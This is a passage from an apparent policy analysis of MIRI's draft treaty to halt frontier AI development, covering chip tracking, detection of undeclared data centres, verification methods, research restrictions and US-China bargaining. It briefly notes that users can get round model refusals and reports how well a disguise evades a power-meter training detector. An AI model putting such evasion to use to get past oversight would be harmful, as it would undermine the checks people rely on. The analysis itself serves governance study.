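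A halt would then have to cover much more than training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and 16 H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so such a model would just fit on the largest cluster that the draft does not cover. Governments would have to lower that limit and look for much smaller groups of chips, although Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

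In large data centres, inspectors would have to check that nobody was using a model for AI research, or that the chips were running only approved models. If they could not do either reliably, Barnett says, states might have to switch the chips off and let their rivals confirm that they were off. The public would then lose the services that MIRI promised to leave in place. A less drastic option might be to keep the strongest models available through the companies' own servers but block their use for AI research. But users can get round such blocks, so inspectors could not rely on model refusals.

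Deleting the dangerous models would not be enough. A company makes many copies of a model's weights during ordinary training, and the company or a thief may have taken another. Even if a government destroyed every copy, it could not prove this to a rival.

Delay makes all this harder. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If research ability lags by a similar amount, a halt at the end of 2026 would come while the strongest research models were still only on a few companies' servers. Without a halt, anyone could download an equally good model by the summer of 2027.

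### Which losses governments could reverse

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, whether or not they want to use it now. Barnett considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspection. He considers six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places nobody can track. The five he thinks almost impossible to reverse are more efficient methods, new approaches that need far less computation, and the development, public release or independent spread of a dangerous model.

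These are one researcher's judgments, without measurements to support them, but the pattern makes sense. A government can reverse a decision about inspections or buy back chips at some expense, but it cannot make people forget a method or be sure that it has found every copy of a file. Barnett also thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return when it comes, and concludes that governments should act early. But if he is right, nobody can be sure that it hasn't already passed.

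He recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chip use, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to their rivals. None of this would stop AI development, and someone who doubts MIRI's forecast of extinction could reasonably support it as insurance. But most of these measures protect the parts of the plan that depend on hardware. The losses that Barnett considers almost irreversible come from research and training new models, and both would continue while governments prepared.

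## Finding the chips and checking their use

The training limits in the MIRI draft work only if inspectors know where the chips are and what they are running. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this job into three tasks: finding existing chips, making sure new ones go to monitored sites, and keeping monitored chips from doing anything forbidden. For each task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the scale of computing below which a method stops working. Enforcement will get closer to that point over time, because better training methods let smaller and smaller sites break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, yet the eight proposals they compared contain fewer measures for that task than for chips already being monitored.

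### Declaring and moving clusters

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared site. It would give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce any chip transfer 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might secretly repair them.

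Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Scher and colleagues would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into shared sites, where the owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A government could find owners who had not come forward by going through sales records, interviewing the technicians who build data centres, offering to buy chips, or sending in the police.

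The 120-day deadline is probably too short for the smallest clusters, and an appendix to the draft gives them two years. The table combines that timetable with the draft's rating of how hard sites of each size are to find.

| H100-equivalents on the site | How hard it is to find | When authorities should have registered it | Time the site needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
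| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Difficult | Year 2 | 2 years |

For all but the largest sites, the deadlines roughly match the time each site would need to finish a banned training run, which is a sensible way to set priorities. But a country that took the full two years would have broken the 120-day rule long before then, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether it was cheating or just slow. A real treaty should use the longer timetable.

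### Finding sites that nobody declared

Scher and colleagues argue that chips already sold must be counted too, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Counting only new chips would be much simpler, and these will soon outnumber the old ones, but ten thousand hidden H100s could finish a banned training run in little more than a day, even if inspectors were watching millions of other chips. Relying on owners to declare their chips voluntarily would not work either, since the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was holding some back.

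According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. Further research could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips.

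Satellites can find the biggest sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and removing that heat takes cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that satellite detection fails below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding it, they can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may well do better than published research.

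More efficient chips would make data centers harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After five years at that rate, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need only about as much electricity as 10,000 H100s do now. Satellites would then struggle to find sites that are easy to find today, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient chips.

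Small clusters matter too, because developers can link them to exceed the draft's limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends countering this with a chip registry, a cap on the memory of unregistered clusters, whistleblower programmes and inspections.

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can, if the country cooperates. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households, while most businesses use far less power at night. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, November 2026) calculates that a cluster of this size with its own meter would almost always stand out. A utility in British Columbia has done similar work. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much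 as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power it sent down its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

A cluster inside a business that already uses a great deal of power would be harder to notice, so inspectors would also have to visit some businesses at random. If k out of N possible sites hide a cluster, the chance that n random visits miss all of them is about

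(1 − k/N)ⁿ.

Inspectors need to find only one site to expose the whole network, so a large secret network is easier to catch than a small one. Parshall estimates that in the United States, fewer than 3,000 visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of exposing a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 24,000 visits a year. On less favourable assumptions, the two figures are about 6,700 and 40,000. American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so a programme of this size would be large but not unreasonable. The estimates assume that inspectors never overlook a cluster they visit. They also don't cover runs as small as the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, where there would be even fewer clusters to find.

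They also assume accurate meter data and leave out sites that generate their own power. A government searching for a company's hidden chips could get such data, but a foreign government that suspected the state itself might not. The smallest cluster that inspectors could detect therefore depends heavily on who is hiding the chips. An honest government could hope to find clusters of a few dozen chips on its own territory, while a foreign government might miss a secret state project hundreds of times larger.

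The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 declared facilities. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres of every kind above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Monitoring only those would be about as big a job as the IAEA's. But there were between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is about what 100 H100s need.

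### Tracking new chips

New chips are the easiest part of the problem, because so few factories can make them. The industry depends on TSMC and ASML, and it gets the high-bandwidth memory that every leading AI chip needs from only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Under the draft, monitors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and assembly to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Monitors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

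Member countries could normally sell each other chips, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after it had left the agreement. The coalition could also cap yearly production so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave.

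Koopmanschap and Barten find no point at which tracking chips would stop working, although stealing enough of them in transit becomes easier if a violation requires fewer chips. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. If less advanced chips became good enough, secret factories might become feasible, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres using their chips. China's own chip industry is a more immediate problem, because tracking its output would require inspectors in Chinese factories, not just records from TSMC and Nvidia.

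### Telling permitted use from banned training

The draft lets people keep running existing models, so inspectors must be able to tell whether chips are running a model or training a new one. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results. Permanent inspection has precedents, such as the two resident inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every commercial nuclear power plant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring by itself.

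Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of checking, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log their activity for later analysis | Serious security problems remain, and companies might have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
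| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers check samples of the declared work | The method needs separate, trusted computing clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people can lie without giving themselves away |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own agents and surveillance | Other countries find it hard to check the evidence |

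Once fully developed, each of the six layers could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only 1 time in 64. But the first three need years of work before they can resist a determined state, and until then the other three would miss it 1 time in 8. The failures would also not be fully independent, because a government that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues were also considering large projects that run thousands of chips for months, so their layers offer less protection against small clusters.

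Connecting chips with slow cables is a simple measure that could help immediately. Training with 2025 methods requires much more data traffic between chips than inference does, so slow cables would make large training runs impractical while still allowing inference. Training methods that need less traffic would weaken this safeguard, and the draft would restrict research on them.

Power meters may also help detect training. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down, using a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations where the operator was not trying to hide training, it detected training in at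 least 96 percent of five-minute recordings and gave a false alarm in 1 percent of recordings without a large training run.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so that rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings, aiming for at most one false alarm per thousand honest runs. The most effective disguise they tried evaded the detector in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs. In a small experiment, the disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to train an equally good model.

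These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the detector on a real data centre. Some legitimate work, such as answering a large batch of questions at once, produces a similar pattern, and the meter cannot reliably distinguish a small permitted training run from a large banned one. An alarm would not prove a violation, but it would be a good reason to inspect the site more closely.

Military and intelligence computers may remain hard to monitor even with better instruments, because governments will not want foreigners near them. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at such sites. A treaty may be impossible without that concession, but a government that wanted to cheat would naturally do so at one of these sites.

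If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one place. They therefore expect monitoring known chips to remain possible however low the limit on training falls.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Chip inspectors would likewise count chips and measure electricity, but they would need to get inside the building, because a data centre training a model looks much the same from outside as one running a chatbot. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, could learn a lot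 by weighing and x-raying trucks at the gates of former missile factories.

### Checking chips from a distance

Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually replace many of the inspectors. A chip could keep a protected record of its work, stop working unless the authorities renewed its licence, or allow them to disable it remotely. The authorities could also check roughly where a chip is by having a server at a known location send it a coded question and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond of the question being sent must be less than about 150 kilometres away. If these mechanisms were reliable, owners would not have to move small clusters into monitored sites.

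Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms good enough to resist a capable state that feared getting caught. Weaker versions might take only months. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips would take another one or two years if the authorities were already tracking those chips, for a total of three to seven years. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the estimate.

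Some of the most useful work of 2026, such as the power-meter detector, doesn't require trusting the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another such method, in which inspectors would record fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a cluster as raw evidence of what the chips did. Neither method can find a hidden site.

Governments could practise some of the checks before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying them on chips the United States sells abroad, using auditor-directed video tours of data centres and audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies give each customer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until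 then, a halt would depend on people physically present in data centres. Even with good on-chip mechanisms, governments would still need to find old chips first, because the owner of a hidden chip could decline to install the update that adds the mechanism.

### Following up suspicions

When someone has credible information about a secret site, a member of the agreement could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Meanwhile, officials from another member country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Over two years, 40 randomly targeted visits would have only about a 2 percent chance of exposing the network that Parshall would catch with almost 3,000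 visits a year. Challenge inspections are therefore useful only when inspectors have a good idea where to look.

The draft also has a serious flaw, because the coalition's Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, the countries whose cheating would matter most, and either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues note that other states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, but a country with a secret project might accept that suspicion rather than let inspectors find proof. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it, and would give the accused country no vote.

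Whistleblowers could provide some of the necessary leads. The draft is meant to protect people who report their own government, which the main nuclear treaty does not do. It offers them confidential channels, forbids retaliation, voids contracts that would silence them, and promises asylum to them and their families. Even a secret network of small clusters would need technicians and electricians, some of whom might fear superintelligence. These protections are worth much less in a country where informers have good reason to fear that they would be unable to reach the border.

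The United States and China would also keep watching each other with satellites, intercepted communications and spies, and would receive everything the technical body collected. The IAEA has needed similar help from member states, whose intelligence contributed to its investigations of undeclared uranium enrichment in Iran and undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. But an intelligence agency that finds a secret data centre may be unwilling to explain how, and other countries would then have to decide whether to believe it.

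## Restricting research on AI methods

Inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, but they cannot easily detect a better training method, which may be a few lines of code that someone remembers. If such methods keep appearing, clusters too small for inspectors to find will eventually be able to train the models the halt is supposed to prevent. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as computation. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they are not excited about it.

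### Why a cap on computation is not enough

If AI methods kept improving steadily, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try. Sudden jumps are harder to prepare for. The transformer cut the computing power needed roughly sevenfold, which equaled about two years of ordinary progress, and a treaty body would have had little warning of it. Research outside deep learning, such as attempts to copy the structure of the brain, might also succeed with few chips. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

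Limits on chips would not stop people from looking for new AI methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with only eight H100s, or with no more computation than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2, around 10²¹ FLOP. One of the 16-chip clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored could do that much computation in about 17 hours.

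Half the innovations may not account for half the progress, though. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher with eight chips may find a promising method but be unable to tell whether it works at scale. A cap would slow research somewhat, but people could still accumulate untested ideas for whoever broke the halt first.

### What the draft forbids and permits

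The draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This covers ways of making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers training across scattered clusters, ways of getting around the FLOP limits, and better AI chips or ways of making them. A division of the coalition's technical body would classify this work as either controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research, so a company could not escape the ban by hiring someone in one country to operate chips in another.

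Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more generally capable. The list of approved techniques for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also help inspectors, because an unfamiliar technique in such a run would suggest forbidden research.

The exemption for narrow applications is harder to apply than it looks. Google researchers introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper on machine translation, and an official might well have approved that work as a narrow application.

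### How many people the ban concerns

Scher and colleagues, whose estimates date from 2025, think governments could keep track of many of the key people in AI research because there are so few of them.

| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | The head of an Amazon AI lab would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model |
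| Researchers at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Reports on six models list 2,708 contributors, and other companies employ more |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main hardware companies | About a million | Staff numbers at ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students of a popular online course |

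The second figure is probably too low by now, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 staff, though many of them are not researchers. Even so, governments already vet far more people than that for access to secrets.

Each country would have an agency to get to know these researchers, explain the rules to them and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place permanent auditors in organisations such as former AI developers. Anyone who accidentally discovered a forbidden method could report it through a secure channel.

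Scher and colleagues would also use incentives. They cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, though employing AI researchers this way would cost much more. Among the harsher measures, they suggest governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

### What inspectors could and could not detect

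*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking or supporting such a ban. Well-known companies are easier to check than secret projects. An AI program could read all their code and report only whether it contained forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run on monitored chips, so a secret project that had discovered a better method could not use it on those chips without being detected.

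A secret project could still use the method on unmonitored chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The best tools against them are ordinary intelligence work and whistleblowers, who could receive large rewards. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Police could also pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who applied. Lie detectors are too unreliable to do more than prompt further investigation.

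Much of the effect would come from deterrence. In *Why a research ban?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. But they expect a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level.

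A rough calculation suggests how much time that would add. At the threefold yearly rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP takes about four years to match today's run of 10²⁴. If progress is proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10 percent stretches those four years to about forty. But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so progress may be closer to proportional to the square root of effort. In that case, the same cut would stretch the four years to only about thirteen. That is a large gain, but Scher and colleagues think the halt may have to last for decades.

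These figures assume that people do the research. Once AI can do it alone, a violator needs only chips and a copy of the model, and there may be nobody left to report the violation. Scher proposes screening everything users ask models and everything the models write, or allowing chips to run only approved models. Neither measure works on chips that inspectors have not found, and nobody can yet prove that a given model is incapable of AI research. By late 2026, AI was already doing a growing share of this work at the leading companies, so a treaty that relied mainly on watching a few thousand people would soon be out of date. Close surveillance of AI systems does, however, raise fewer objections than close surveillance of scientists.

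### Earlier attempts to restrict science

The history of nuclear physics suggests that restricting research can help. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how Leo Szilard and his colleagues began withholding papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. In 1946 Congress went further and made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside government. Yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so secrecy did not hold back a determined state for long.

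*Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review of such precedents, gives reasons why nuclear secrecy worked as well as it did. A single design could save years of experiments, censors knew which numbers to look for, and bomb-makers needed factories that were hard to hide. AI researchers, by contrast, take their knowledge with them when they move to a rival company, and a harmless method can look much like a dangerous one. They can also rent chips from a cloud provider instead of building their own facilities, although a halt that monitored large data centres would remove most of that difference.

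Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent for restricting research, and probably a closer one. The United States classified encryption as a munition in 1954. Academics published a fundamentally new kind in 1976 anyway, and activists later printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of its export restrictions. AI methods are just as easy to copy, and the businesses that want them are much richer.

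The treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept tens of thousands of people working on such weapons for about two decades. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice any large AI project, but that looks optimistic given the Soviet program, at least for a closed society.

Limits on human cloning have held up better. Many countries ban it, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, although scientists had cloned a sheep by 1996 and monkeys by 2018. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds two similar cases. Opposition has prevented even research on geoengineering, and regulators have nearly eliminated trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. AI Impacts argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping an existing technology from spreading.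 That supports an early ban on research, but governments and companies had less military and financial incentive to pursue human cloning or these trials than they have to pursue AI.

### Publication and free speech

Governments could not recall methods already published, because copies would reappear as fast as anyone removed them. The draft does not depend on recalling them, since Scher and colleagues chose its computing limits with the methods of mid-2025 in mind. Later discoveries are a bigger worry. Many are still secret, and Barnett and Scher point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that companies increasingly keep their methods to themselves for commercial reasons. Barnett and Scher want much better protection against theft, but an important method is often small enough for an employee to remember.

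In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a serious constitutional obstacle. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government action that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to overcome that presumption. A treaty could not override the First Amendment, though rules about chips and trained weights would probably be easier to defend in court.

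A judge who accepted MIRI's forecast might find the threat sufficient to stop someone who was about to publish a recipe for superintelligence. It would be much harder to justify blocking a paper that showed how to make training 20 percent cheaper, even though many such papers produce the steady progress that the draft is meant to stop. American officials might therefore do better to restrict experiments and funding than to censor papers. Cutting public funds would have a limited effect, since private companies do most of the leading work.

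Freedom of inquiry would suffer even if the courts allowed all this. Governments would be questioning scientists, reading their code and tracking their jobs, usually without evidence of wrongdoing. Scher warns that officials could misuse some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check governments' and companies' safety claims.

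That last concern leads Plan A to almost the opposite policy. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would make nearly all AI research public immediately, while keeping model weights and some data secret. Companies would then have less reason to look for better methods, because rivals would see every discovery at once. The plan's rough guess is that about 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak, compared with 14 percent under the strictest secrecy it considers. It accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a greater worry than secret projects.

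Critics of Plan A complain that it leaves research largely unrestricted, and that penalties for sharing new methods would be the most effective way available to slow AI progress. This is somewhat unfair, since regulators under Plan A would limit how fast methods improved and could ban particular algorithms. But the critics are right that a published breakthrough would reach every hidden cluster, and nobody could take it back. Openness makes more sense under Plan A, where outsiders need to judge a series of new models, than under a halt that allows no new frontier models.

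### Whether alignment research would stay legal

Most alignment research would remain legal under the draft. The articles on research don't mention alignment research, and they restrict only work that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Researchers could still study existing models, try to work out what their weights do, test ways of monitoring them and develop theory. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations from the limits on training.

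Restrictions on research are hard to apply to methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Training on human feedback did both, and an official applying the draft treaty's rules in 2017 would have had good reasons both to approve it and to ban it. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Researchers themselves often cannot tell until they have done the experiment, and under some versions of the ban a wrong guess could send them to prison. Many would sensibly avoid work that might be banned, and some useful alignment research would never happen.

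Some critics also object that alignment research goes faster with more capable models and more chips. Supporters of a halt reply that researchers who needed more than the halt allowed could ask for an exemption. But either the United States or China could veto the exemption, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety.

The draft should explicitly permit alignment research. It already lets researchers ask which work is allowed, but it should also protect from prosecution anyone who relies on the answer. Someone would still have to refuse alignment projects that were likely to make general models much stronger, and would sometimes misjudge which projects those were.

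## Getting states to agree and keeping them in

Inspections and research bans work only where governments accept them. The United States and China would have to accept them first, and each would be giving up a technology that it fears the other might get. Whether they would agree depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is, and on how sure each is that the other will stop too.

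### When a state would rather stop

Suppose two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and halting. Winning alone is worth 10 to a state and losing is worth 0. Each state gets 5 if both race and share the win, or if both halt. If anyone builds superintelligence, there is a probability p of a catastrophe worth −100 to each state. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives. The table gives the first state's expected payoff.

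| First state's choice | If the other state halts | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 5 | −100p |
| Race | 10 − 110p | 5 − 105p |

A state that races while its rival halts, for example, has a chance 1 − p of gaining 10 and a chance p of losing 100, so its expected value is 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. Halting along with the rival would give it 5, so racing is better only if p is below about 4.5 percent. Leaders who put the danger at 10 percent would expect −1 from racing and 5 from halting, and would have no reason to cheat.

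If the other state races, however, racing back is better by 5(1 − p), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. This is because the rival has already created the danger, and the first state can still try for a share of the prize. So two governments that both believe in a 10 percent risk could halt together or race together, and neither would gain by changing course alone. This is an assurance game. If both put the risk below 4.5 percent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off stopping.

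If q is the probability that the other state will really halt, halting is the better choice when

q > (1 − p) / 21p.

| Leader's estimate of p | How sure the leader must be that the other side will halt |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

Fear of superintelligence can thus make up for a lack of trust. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a case in which one government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has just enough doubt to hesitate. If the first puts the chance at 90 percent and the second at 10 percent, the first needs almost no assurance that its rival will comply, but the second still needs nearly even odds.

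Fear of losing, by contrast, makes a government less willing to halt. A government that expects the winner to dominate it forever might value losing at −50 instead of 0. With p at 10 percent, it would have to be 89 percent sure that its rival would halt too, up from 43 percent.

The example also assumes that two states racing are no more dangerous than one. If a race makes developers careless and raises the risk from 10 to 15 percent, a state does slightly better by halting even if its rival continues (−10 instead of −10.75). This could be an argument for halting alone, but a government would need to be very confident in its estimates to act on such a small difference.

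Inspections can help deter cheating by leaders who see less danger. Suppose a cheater who gets caught in time faces a race instead of an easy win. For a leader who puts p at 3 percent, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds 35 percent. For a leader who puts p at 1 percent, that chance must exceed 79 percent. A leader who sees no danger would cheat unless detection were certain, so inspections cannot entirely replace persuasion.

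Yudkowsky and Soares address such leaders in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book. They think people who expect countries to defect are imagining a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They concede some state might gamble at those odds, but say the real odds are far worse. In the example, a 5 percent risk barely makes restraint worthwhile, and only if a government is over 90 percent sure its rival will hold back too. Leaders would therefore have to believe the risk is well above 5 percent, but would not have to share MIRI's near-certainty.

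### The two founders

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would make up an Executive Council that sets policy and the budget and appoints the head of the technical body for a four-year term. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly as AI changed.

The council would also decide whether a country had broken the agreement. Either founder could block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. So the two would have to rely mainly on watching each other and on each knowing that the other could start racing again.

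Other countries would have much less say. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. By joining, India or France would accept rules that the United States and China could change without them. Scher and colleagues expect countries with large economies or armed forces to join only if membership serves their interests, and they leave the council's size to negotiation. More seats would make it easier for countries to join, but the agreement would be harder to run because every new council member would get a veto.

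The main reward for joining is continued use of AI chips under supervision. Members could also normally buy more chips, while the coalition would normally block sales of chips and chip-making machines to outsiders. MIRI also proposes technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members, and bans on importing AI services from countries that stay out. Outsiders could still rent supervised chips in member countries over the internet, unless the coalition banned that too.

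Taiwan needs a special arrangement. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island and would not want a treaty to treat it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but has declared itself bound by the NPT's principles. It admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar agreement could cover its chip factories. The legal form would probably be easier to settle than the politics, because the council would give Beijing a say in how Taiwan's most important industry operates.

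### Why some countries could stay out

MIRI does not require every country to join, even though a single reckless project could make everyone else's restraint useless. It argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close partners would control the chips. No outsider could build state-of-the-art AI hardware without the few companies that make the chips, the memory and the machines. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, also on the book's website, estimates that copying this supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade. Meanwhile, the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete.

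MIRI still wants at least as many members as the NPT, which has 191, because non-member states can create problems even if they don't build superintelligence. Members would have to spend money monitoring them, and a member that wanted to cheat could move its research to one of them. Companies in non-member states could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance. Researchers who had lost their jobs might also move to these states, although the draft forbids people from member countries to assist banned research anywhere.

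MIRI concedes that better methods discovered outside the coalition could eventually cancel its hardware advantage, but expects a state with few chips to need many years for this. That is plausible for a small country starting from scratch, but less so for one that has hired a few dozen people from leading AI companies, since many past improvements in training needed only a handful of chips to discover.

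China is trying to build its own version of every step in the chip supply chain, so a coalition without it would control much less. Most other countries could join later without much harm, provided the coalition could deal with any that tried to build superintelligence in the meantime.

### From first talks to a full ban

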